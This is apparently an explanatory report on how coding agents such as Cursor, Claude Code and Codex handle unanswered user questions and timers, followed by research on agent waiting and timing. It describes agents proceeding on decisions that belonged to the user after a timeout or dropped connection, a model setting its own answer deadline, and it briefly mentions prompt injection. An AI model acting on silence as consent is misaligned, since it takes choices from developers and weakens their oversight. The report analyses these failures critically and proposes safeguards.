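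A Cursor employee confirmed the fault in the same thread and explained it. While a question is open, the editor keeps a connection to Cursor's servers, and network equipment may close that connection if it stays idle too long. The parts of the editor that handle terminal commands and file edits check for this, but the part that handles questions did not. When the connection closed, that part got an empty result, which the software treated as a skip.

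This may not have been the only cause. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a Cursor employee defends the timeout as the best default for most users, which suggests that Cursor also chose to have one. Users in that thread had received up to ten questions at once, some needing investigation. When time ran out, they lost the answers they had already written.

The panel also stayed on screen after it stopped working. According to *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a report from June, the agent ignored any answer submitted after the timeout, yet the chat still appeared busy. New messages waited in a queue until the user pressed "Stop". Cursor replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user then tested a version that should have included the change, and three panels still timed out: one left untouched, one with some text typed in and one with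 an option selected but not submitted.

Cursor later told Baillie that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting and the question stays open if the connection drops. Users had asked for a separate timeout message, but Cursor did not add one because it had removed the situation in which a question could be skipped without the user. That is enough unless another fault produces an empty result, which the model would again treat as the user's decision.

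### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.198 on 1 July. If a user did not answer a question within 60 seconds, this version told the model that the user might be away and to use its best judgement. *Claude Code: Anatomy of a Misfeature* (Alders, 2026) reproduces part of a session in which this happened. Alders discloses that Claude did most of the research for the article, but the timeline rests on public release records.

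The panel looked like any other question for the first 40 seconds, then showed a countdown, according to nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), which retells Alders's analysis. None of the thirty entries in Anthropic's release notes mentioned the timer, but Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an independent summary of the release, listed new environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) for away-from-keyboard ("AFK") countdowns and timeouts.

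Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour early on 2 July as issue 73125 in Claude Code's public issue tracker. Within an hour, another user had posted the name of the variable that controlled the timeout. The issue collected 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments. Version 2.1.200 reversed the default on 3 July. According to Anthropic's release notes, question panels no longer continue by default, but users can opt in to an idle timeout.

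Accounts differ on what the timer submitted. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, says it adopts the preselected option, and *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026) also says the agent picks an answer. The better evidence is the message that Alders found in the program, which reported no response and left the choice to the model. Alders's session also shows that Claude Code "continued without an answer". The difference matters when someone later checks who made a decision, because a preselected option could look like the user's choice.

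According to nocode.tech, if the user had answered only some of the questions when the timer ran out, those answers were submitted and the model guessed the rest. This can be worse than submitting nothing. Suppose the panel asks whether to delete an old table and then whether to back it up first. If a developer selects "delete" and the timer runs out while they check the disk space, the model has approval to delete the table and has to guess whether to back it up.

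### The developer's reason and the users' objections

Thariq, the developer responsible for the question tool, apologised on the forum Hacker News. Users had complained that questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and the timer was an attempt to help. Feedback inside Anthropic had been good, but Thariq agreed that the timer should have been optional and mentioned in the release notes.

Thariq also wrote that the tool was never meant as a safety gate but had become one for some users. The timer did not apply when Claude Code asked for permission to run a command or for approval of a plan, but nocode.tech points out that many teams turn those prompts off or approve deployment commands in advance. For these teams, a question such as "staging or production?" may be a person's last chance to stop a mistake.

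Permission prompts have since become rarer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier (a model that assesses whether an action is safe) has by default approved or denied most permission requests for customers on several plans since August. Anthropic reports that the classifier did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. But checking whether a command is safe doesn't necessarily show which of two safe designs the user wants, so questions still matter.

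Another objection came from Alders, who asked what happens when several agents put questions to one user in the same minute. If three questions arrive together and each takes 25 seconds to answer, the user finishes the third after 75 seconds, by which time its timer has expired. A Hacker News commenter added that questions are also a last defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads.

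Claude Code still offers the timer, with a choice of 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or "never", which is the default. In October, *askUserQuestionTimeout が効かない／効きすぎるときの見分け方* ("How to tell when askUserQuestionTimeout has no effect or too much"; claudehowto, 2026) described two complaints about this setting. One user had chosen "never", yet the agent continued after 200 seconds. The environment variable on that user's system was set to 200,000 milliseconds, which would explain it, since nocode.tech reports that the variables override the setting. The other user had chosen 60 seconds and the agent kept waiting, which wastes time but, unlike the first fault, doesn't let the agent act after its user has told it not to.

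In November, Anthropic removed another way for a question to time out, according to the Claude Code changelog (2026). Other programs can run Claude Code and pass it the user's answers. If such a program adds an undocumented timeout field to an answer, Claude Code now rejects it. In some cloud sessions, Anthropic also stopped customers' scripts from replacing the user's answer before the model reads it.

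Even without a timer, an agent may decide not to ask. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a passage from Claude Code's standing instructions that tells the model that the user isn't watching and that a question would block the work. Milco got the passage from the agent, which makes it weaker evidence than Anthropic's documents. If the passage is accurate, a user who sets the timer to "never" could still return to find that the agent made the choice without asking.

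### Codex's timer and its questions that don't block

In Codex, the model asks the user a question by calling a tool. An optional field in that call sets how many milliseconds the program showing the question waits before resolving it without the user. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026) traces the 60-second timeouts that users saw in Codex's planning mode to this field. It recommends either a standing instruction telling Codex to omit the field or a script that removes it before the question reaches the user. The script is safer because the model might not follow the instruction.

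The agent that needs an answer can therefore also set the deadline for it. In Claude Code, the user controls this setting, which is better because an agent under pressure to finish could choose a short deadline. A Hacker News commenter wrote that OpenAI had refused to let users disable the 60-second timeout, and that some had changed Codex's open-source code to disable it themselves.

By September, OpenAI was testing a way for the agent to continue with other steps while its questions wait for answers. Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* describes the feature in an alpha release. A small indicator shows how many questions are waiting. The user can open them when convenient and move between them without losing a draft.

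A new question shows a countdown that disappears when the user opens the question or starts typing. Drafts survive a lost connection, and the user can't submit or skip anything until the connection returns. These features would have prevented much of what went wrong in Cursor. As of 5 September, OpenAI had not put them in a stable release.

If the user skips a question in this version, the agent receives no reply, so it can't tell a skipped question from one the user hasn't answered yet. It may then remind a developer about a question they have already decided to skip. Cursor also conflated the two cases, but it did so by reporting unanswered questions to the model as skipped.

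The harder problem is what the agent does while it waits. In Vaughan's example, the agent renames something in a program and asks whether the old name should keep working. It can safely update unrelated tests in the meantime. But if it removes the old name from forty files, it has assumed the answer is "no", and a "yes" from the developer will mean redoing the work. The agent therefore has to work out which steps depend on the answer and leave them until last.

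### From detecting loss to granting permission

When TCP's retransmission timer expires, the sender transmits the data again, and it still accepts the original acknowledgment if that arrives late. A coding agent's timer also expires when no reply has come within a set time, but the agent then makes a decision that belonged to the user.

Cursor and Claude Code went wrong at different points. When Cursor's connection closed, the software recorded that the user had skipped the question, and the agent treated this as consent to its own choices. Claude Code accurately told the model that nobody had answered, but also told it to proceed. The separate timeout message that Cursor's users wanted would have corrected Cursor's record, but it would not have helped with Claude Code, whose message already mentioned the timeout.

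Sixty seconds is also too short to detect a lost question reliably. Seventeen of the invented developer's 20 answers took longer than that, whereas TCP's starting timeout is long enough for nearly all connections.

A short timer does little harm if the agent uses it only to start on other work, such as an unrelated test. The agent can do that without knowing why the developer hasn't answered.

### A limited time to veto

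The idea that a computer might act unless someone stops it long predates coding agents. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) describes ten levels of automation for underwater robots. At the fifth level, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the human approves. At the sixth, it chooses an action and informs the human in plenty of time to stop it.

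Claude Code 2.1.198 was closer to the sixth level than the fifth, but it didn't tell users what it was about to do, which they need to know for a veto to be useful. In Alders's session, the agent asked its questions, waited a minute and only then set out its plan, so there was nothing to veto during the wait. A minute is also not much time, especially when the countdown appears only for the last 20 seconds.

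A fairer version would state the plan first: "I will keep the old column names and start the import at 15:30 unless you stop me." The developer can then respond to a definite proposal and knows what will happen if they do nothing. But this doesn't protect a developer who never sees the message. A visible deadline may also rush the developer's judgement, as it may have done with drug reviewers. An agent should use a veto period only for steps it can undo, and preferably only when there is some sign that the developer is there, such as a recent message.

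### The case for proceeding

Waiting for an answer can waste hours. One person who replied to Thariq had left Claude Code to work on a project for hours and came back to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question.

Suppose a developer leaves at 18:00 as an agent starts a six-hour job. At 18:10 the agent asks whether to call a column "customer_id" or "client_id". If it waits until the developer answers at 08:45 the next morning, it finishes at 14:35. If it picks a name itself, it finishes around midnight. If the guess is wrong, correcting it in the morning takes 20 minutes, so the job is done by 09:05.

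A simple rule is that the agent should proceed on a guess if p × C < W, where p is the chance that the guess is wrong, C is the time needed to correct it and W is the time saved by not waiting. For the column name, p is one half and C is 20 minutes, so the expected correction time is 10 minutes. W is 5 hours 50 minutes, so the agent should proceed.

The rule is less helpful when a mistake is serious. Even if p is only 5%, the same saving justifies proceeding only if the harm from a wrong guess is equivalent to less than about 117 lost hours. Losing customers' data could do far more harm than that, and some of it would fall on people who had no say in the decision. The agent also has to estimate p itself, even though it asked the question because it was unsure.

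Many choices are easy to reverse only at first. Renaming a column takes seconds when one file uses it, longer when 30 do, and much longer once another company's software depends on it. The agent can keep C low by first doing the work that doesn't depend on the name. If that takes four of the remaining 5 hours 50 minutes, the agent can finish it by 22:10 and have only 1 hour 50 minutes of work left while it waits. Waiting then delays the job until 10:35 instead of 14:35, so guessing would save less time.

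Developers can also tell the agent before they leave how to work without them. A Hacker News commenter reported good results from telling Claude that they were going to make dinner and that it should work alone for two hours, or from asking it to show them its results before making any structural change. Such instructions tell the agent how much it may decide and for how long, which an agent relying on a timer can only guess from the user's silence.

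### One question under four defaults

Instead of proceeding without an answer, an agent can wait indefinitely, treat silence as a refusal, or let the request expire after a long limit. Claude Code now waits for an answer unless the user opts into a timeout. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, questions and permission requests both pause the agent until it gets a response. A sample agent from Microsoft treats an unanswered approval request as refused. Cloudflare's version keeps an approval request open for seven days.

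In November, Claude Code also gained a setting that immediately denies any action that would normally bring up a permission prompt. The agent then continues with its turn. This suits jobs that run overnight, when nobody would see the prompt.

Suppose an agent updating a shop's checkout page asks the developer at 18:10, "Should I switch to the new address form?" The developer has gone home and answers at 09:00, "No, it doesn't save flat numbers." The agent could be working on a branch, a separate copy of the code that customers don't use, or switching the form could mean deploying it to production.

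| Default on silence | On a branch | In production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | The dependent work stops for 14 hours 50 minutes | Customers keep the old form |
| Refuse after one hour | The agent keeps the old form and finishes overnight | Customers keep the old form, and the agent reports that it did not deploy |
| Expire after seven days | The same as waiting, because the answer comes first | The same as waiting |
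| Proceed after 60 seconds | The agent switches forms, then spends 20 minutes switching back | Customers use the faulty form overnight |

On the branch, refusing works best here only because the developer happened to want the old form. If the answer had been yes, proceeding would have been better, since refusing would have left the agent to add the new form in the morning. Either mistake would have been easy to correct.

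In production, proceeding is much worse than the alternatives. If the shop receives ten orders an hour, about 150 customers will have used the new form by 09:00. The agent can restore the old form in minutes, but it can't recover the flat numbers that customers typed and the form didn't save. A step is therefore reversible only if the agent can undo what happened while it was in effect, as well as restore the old code.

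If the developer is on leave for a fortnight, the "wait" default keeps the question open until they return, and someone may then approve a deployment that no longer makes sense. With the seven-day limit, the request expires first and has to be submitted again with up-to-date details. But the agent should tell someone well before the week is over, or the team may not notice that the job has stopped.

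If the agent keeps the old form when the timer runs out, it shouldn't record that "the developer refused the new form". That would be inventing a decision, just as Cursor did with its skips. It should record that nobody answered by 19:10 and that it kept the old form for that reason. It also shouldn't try to make the same change another way, such as by adding the new form to a different page that customers use.

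Treating silence as a refusal has a clear meaning only for yes-or-no questions. If the agent asks which of two databases to change, a refusal has to mean changing neither.

### Requirements for a question timer

If a question has a timer, the user should see from the start both the timer and what the agent will do when it runs out. A line such as "If you don't answer by 18:40, I'll keep the old form" takes little space. With such a line, Claude Code's users would have known about the timer during the 40 seconds when the question seemed to be an ordinary one.

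The timer should stop when the user opens the question, selects an option or types, as in Codex's September design. It also needs to allow for a user who is checking something in another window, which a button marked "I'm working on this" would do. The agent can later ask whether the user is still looking into it, but it shouldn't restart the countdown without telling them.

An answer can arrive at almost the same moment as the timeout, so the program has to decide which came first. As with the two payment approvals, it should check and change the question's state in a single step. Otherwise, the panel could show that an answer went through when the agent has already continued without it.

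What happens to a late answer depends on how far the agent has got:

- If the agent hasn't yet acted on its assumption, it uses the answer as though it had arrived on time.
- If it has acted but can undo the work, it shows the user what it would change and then makes the correction.
- If it can't undo the work, it tells the user plainly that the answer came too late and what it has done, and keeps the text they typed.

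The program should save partial answers as drafts and leave the question open until the user submits the whole set. If the agent may proceed without the remaining answers, it should check that the ones it has make sense on their own. In the old table example, "delete" without an answer about the backup should count as no answer.

The agent should also keep a list of its assumptions where the user will see it on returning, since a line buried in hours of output would be much easier to miss. For the column name, an entry might read: "No answer by 18:40. Used customer_id in 12 files. You can still change it before the import." The user can then see where to look and when the choice becomes harder to reverse.

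An expired timer should not give an agent permission to take a step it can't reverse. Claude Code's exemption for permission prompts followed part of this rule, but it depended on the kind of panel displayed. If a deployment command already has standing approval, the answer to "staging or production?" decides where it runs, so that question needs the same protection. If the timer expires, the deployment should stay on hold, just as an open circuit breaker blocks requests.

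## Experiments with agents that choose when to check again

Most of the timers described so far follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. Researchers have also tested whether a language model can choose its own waits. TCP's timer uses only past reply times, but a model can also take into account what it is waiting for. It might allow more time for a large download than for a small one, or more for a question about a configuration file than for one about a column name. Most of these experiments used simulated machines, which differ from people in ways that matter for waiting.

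### Predicting how long an operation will take

In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models three operations to run on a simulated Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers managed by software that starts, stops and moves programs. On average, updating a program took 35 seconds, restarting a service took 45, and adding copies of a database took 55. Once an operation was running, the agent could sleep for as long as it chose or check the status, which was "pending" or "done".

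The simulation drew each delay from a Gamma distribution, which can describe the total time of several random stages in a row. It used the equivalent of 20 stages, so most delays fell close to the mean. Before each attempt, the model read a record of earlier attempts that listed the command, the time it had slept and the number of checks. Nobody retrained the models, so any improvement had to come from this record.

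The score penalises both extra checks and lateness, and lower is better:

- score = number of checks × e^((time of the last check − time the operation took) / time the operation took)

If a restart takes 45 seconds and the agent checks once at 60, it scores e^(15/45), or 1.40, where lower is better. If it checks at 30 and again at exactly 45, it scores 2. A single late check beats two checks, the second exactly on time, unless it is late by more than 69% of the restart time, so the score favours a long first wait. The prompt also encouraged this by recommending that the agent start with a cautious guess, then shorten each successful wait by 10–20%.

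She and her colleagues tested four models over 12 attempts and plotted the results without giving exact scores. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and quickly shortened them. GPT-5.1 scored well from the start and changed little. Qwen3-Next slept for 60 seconds every time and scored reasonably well only because that wait happened to suit these operations.

A longer run with a fifth model, Kimi K2, shows how such learning can go wrong. Its first guesses were 60 seconds for adding database copies, 90 for the restart and 120 for the update, the reverse of the true order. Later it cut its wait for the restart in steps from 90 seconds to 45, then to 40 because it mistook its own shorter waits for a faster system. Restarts take 45 seconds on average, and about a third finish within 40. The record showed how long the model had slept, not when the operation had finished. A chat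 message shows when the person sent it, so an agent waiting for a developer can avoid this mistake.

She and her colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out disturbances such as network delays, that they studied mainly the first 12 attempts, and that the prompt supplied the strategy. They also compared the models only with one another, though a simple running average for each operation might have done just as well after a few attempts. The models' advantage would be on the first attempt at something new, but Kimi K2's guesses suggest that relying on it is risky.

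### Notifications instead of checks

Checking for a reply costs money even when it bothers nobody. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. Each step, in which the model reads its history and decides what to do next, cost 11 cents on average at list prices. At that rate, an agent that checked for a developer's answer once a minute from 17:50 to 08:50 would cost about $99. An ordinary program can watch the inbox for almost nothing and wake the model when a reply arrives.

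Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, measured how much email notifications help a simulated office assistant. The assistant worked on a long document, which took simulated time, while emails arrived at random, each with its own urgency and deadline. In the ordinary loop, it saw new emails only after finishing its current piece of writing. In the two alternatives, it either checked at fixed intervals or received each email at once and could interrupt its writing.

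| When the assistant sees an email | Average time to first response (simulated units) | Emails that missed their deadline | Score on the main task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the current piece of work | 12.71 | 53.3% | 100% |
| At fixed intervals | 10.74 | 43.5% | 99% |
| On arrival | 6.92 | 31.0% | 99% |

These figures average two versions of the task, one with a single long piece of writing and one with shorter milestones. The shorter milestones cut the ordinary loop's missed deadlines from 60% to 47%, because the assistant checked its inbox more often. Immediate notification worked best in both versions and did almost no harm to the main task.

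In a second simulation, a tutor had to teach while food was cooking. With one dish, the tutor succeeded 27% of the time with the ordinary loop, 92% when it checked at intervals, and 94% when it was notified immediately. It also succeeded 94% of the time when a fixed rule handled each kitchen signal before the model regained control. With several dishes, the fixed rule saved 91% of the time-critical ones and the model saved 94%. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the signal promptly, and the model's judgement about when to react added little.

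The experiment shows how an agent should receive people's answers. If a developer replies while an agent is writing tests, for example, the agent should see the reply immediately. The experiment doesn't show how well an agent waits for people, because others were waiting for the email assistant.

Most models can't read anything new until they finish the current step. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) removed this limit by running several streams of one model side by side with shared memory. The model can then receive new input while it is reasoning, without restarting. The researchers split each of 500 maths problems into an incomplete question and a missing detail, which arrived after a set number of reasoning steps. Another test used 513 pairs of images, with the model starting from a faulty image and later receiving the correct one.

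Qwen 3 models could use the late information in both tests without special training. Accuracy fell as the information arrived later, and fell faster for images, partly because the model had sometimes already answered. However, an agent solving a maths problem has no actions to undo when late information arrives, unlike an agent that has already changed a database.

Immediate access to events can also distract a model. When Yakushev and colleagues had Qwen models watch system logs for faults, one spent so long on unrelated problems that it fell behind and found fewer than 10% of the faults. Adding an instruction to focus only on resource problems raised the share it found to 56%.

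### Whether models notice that time has passed

A model does nothing between messages. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes this as isolation from time. The model has to work out from clues such as timestamps whether the developer took a minute or a weekend to answer.

Recent models are good at estimating how long a task took when they can see timestamps and other clues. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long they had spent on tasks they had just finished. With the usual clues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without them, its typical error rose to a factor of 5.4, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 were off by a factor of about 2.6. The largest errors came mostly from short exam questions.

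Predicting how long a task would take was harder. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' estimates for agent tasks were five to ten times too long. In AgentTime, the three newer models' forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and most were too high. An agent that tells a developer to expect a question at three o'clock may therefore need the answer well before then.

The agents also differed in how closely they kept to a requested working time. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12 times as long and Fable 1.9 times. This test is harder than waiting for a person because the agent had to fill the time with useful work. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then slept until time was up. Sleeping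 is a fault when a user wants an hour's work, but an agent waiting for an answer can leave the timing to a program.

Giving an agent a clock doesn't ensure that it acts on the time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared when people and agents chose to look up old information again, such as a weather forecast. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that the agents failed even when they had timestamps.

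In one scenario from *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The four models that showed their reasoning nearly always checked the date. Yet 116 of 346 answers to questions of this kind treated the appointment as upcoming even though the model's reasoning had identified it as past. Two models accounted for almost all of these errors, and one made none. The errors were no less common after longer gaps.

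Putting the current date in the user's message cut the number of such answers from 71 to 28 out of 118. Stating that the appointment had passed cut it from 73 to none out of 123. But about half of the answers then contained wording associated with a completed appointment, although nobody had recorded whether the user went. Some of that wording was hedged, so the share of answers that assumed the user went is probably lower.

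The program that runs an agent could use the same remedy. When it wakes the model, it could include a line such as "You asked 15 hours ago, the developer has been at work for five minutes, and nobody has answered." The model then doesn't have to calculate the wait or work out whether a planned 18:30 start has passed.

Regularly showing agents the time left can also change their behaviour. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. The agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when each message also showed the time left. They almost always agreed when the limit was on the number of messages instead, so they were clearly able to negotiate. Repeating the original time limit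 didn't reliably help, and some models responded better to urgent wording than to a countdown.

### From simulated delays to human replies

The delays in Learning to Wait have far shorter tails than human replies. In a Gamma distribution of that shape, 99% of delays end within 1.6 times the mean, while about 3% of the Enron email replies took more than ten times the mean. As a silence lengthens, the expected remaining wait shrinks for the paper's delays but grows for human replies. A restart that is still running after 45 seconds has another eight or nine seconds to go on average, so the agent does best to wait a little longer. The invented developer who hasn't answered after ten minutes will take almost three more hours on average, if an answer comes at all.

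Delays on real machines can also have long tails. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues analysed, only 4% of the operations that agents started took more than a minute, but these accounted for 85% of the total time spent on all the operations agents started. Results from delays of 35 to 55 seconds may therefore not carry over even to an agent's own tools.

Every simulated operation also finished eventually, so an agent could score well without learning when to stop waiting. The score measures lateness relative to the time the operation took, so it is undefined for a question that nobody ever answers.

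In addition, a status check combines looking for a reply with sending a reminder, which are separate actions when an agent is waiting on a person. Looking in the inbox doesn't disturb the developer, and notifications make it unnecessary, but a reminder interrupts the developer and may change when, or whether, they answer. The useful decisions for an agent are when to send a reminder and when to give up, and She and colleagues tested neither.

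*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an agent's situation by using a simulated phone. In one task, the user tells the agent to ask colleagues who is ordering a cab, and to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. The models tested were released in 2024 and 2025, and the best score on timed tasks like this was 8.5%. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting completed none because its reasoning took too long, but it scored 34% when reasoning took no simulated time. *ARE* (2025), an earlier account of the same tasks, gives a limit of five minutes for the timed ones, too short to include a wait for someone to come out of a meeting or reply the next morning.

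*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) tested an agent in 21 games of Mafia with 64 human players. In these games, players discuss their suspicions in a group chat and vote one another out. One player in each game was an agent that repeatedly decided whether to speak or wait, and it received a prompt to hold back if it had sent more than its share of messages. It sent about as many messages per round as the human players, and they identified it only 60% of the time. The most talkative players were the most likely to be voted out, which hints that people penalize sending too many messages, though what those players wrote may also have aroused suspicion. The agent never had to decide what to do about an unanswered question.

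### Designing a test with people

The scoring could start from the model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, which has separate penalties for delay, for each question that interrupts the person, and for the time the person spends answering. In one example, letting the agent withdraw a question made it ask sooner. The chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75%, but the total penalty fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55. If the score had counted only interruptions, the agent that couldn't withdraw questions would have scored better.

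But that model has no reminders, and the person is equally likely to be available in every period, so there are no nights or weekends. Suppose an agent asks which database to change at 17:50, and the developer answers at 08:50 the next day:

| What the agent does | Delay | Reminders | Acts without an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sends reminders on TCP's doubling schedule | 15 hours | 5 | No |
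| Sends none outside working hours | 15 hours | 0 | No |
| Picks a database after an hour | 1 hour | 0 | Yes |

A score based only on delay would put the guess first and treat the other two as equal. Counting each reminder as three minutes of the developer's time, in line with Damgaard and Gravert's rough estimate, would put the second strategy 15 minutes ahead of the first. The test should report unauthorised actions separately, because an agent could otherwise offset them by saving enough time elsewhere. The agent can work on copies of both databases, so that no real data is lost and the testers can still see what a wrong choice would have destroyed.

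Testers have to arrange for some participants to ignore certain questions, without the agent being able to tell which, because unanswered questions may otherwise be too rare. If an agent wrongly proceeds after 1% of unanswered questions, testers need about 300 unanswered questions for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. If people left only one question in 21 unanswered, as in the invented record, the agent would have to ask about 6,300 questions to get that many.

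Recorded reply times are enough for testing an agent's first wait, but not its reminders, because they can't show how a person would have reacted to one more message. Testing reminders requires a randomised trial over several weeks, including weekends and days off. The testers should assign each person to one strategy, since an annoying reminder about one question may affect that person's answers to the others. They should also track whether people mute the agent or take longer to answer later questions.

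In one group, the agent's model should choose how long to wait before checking again. In another, a simple timer should set the wait from each person's past reply times in working hours. A third group could use the same model with a program that supplies the elapsed working time. Comparing the three would show whether the model chooses better waits than the timer, and whether any weakness comes from poor judgement or from errors in tracking elapsed time.
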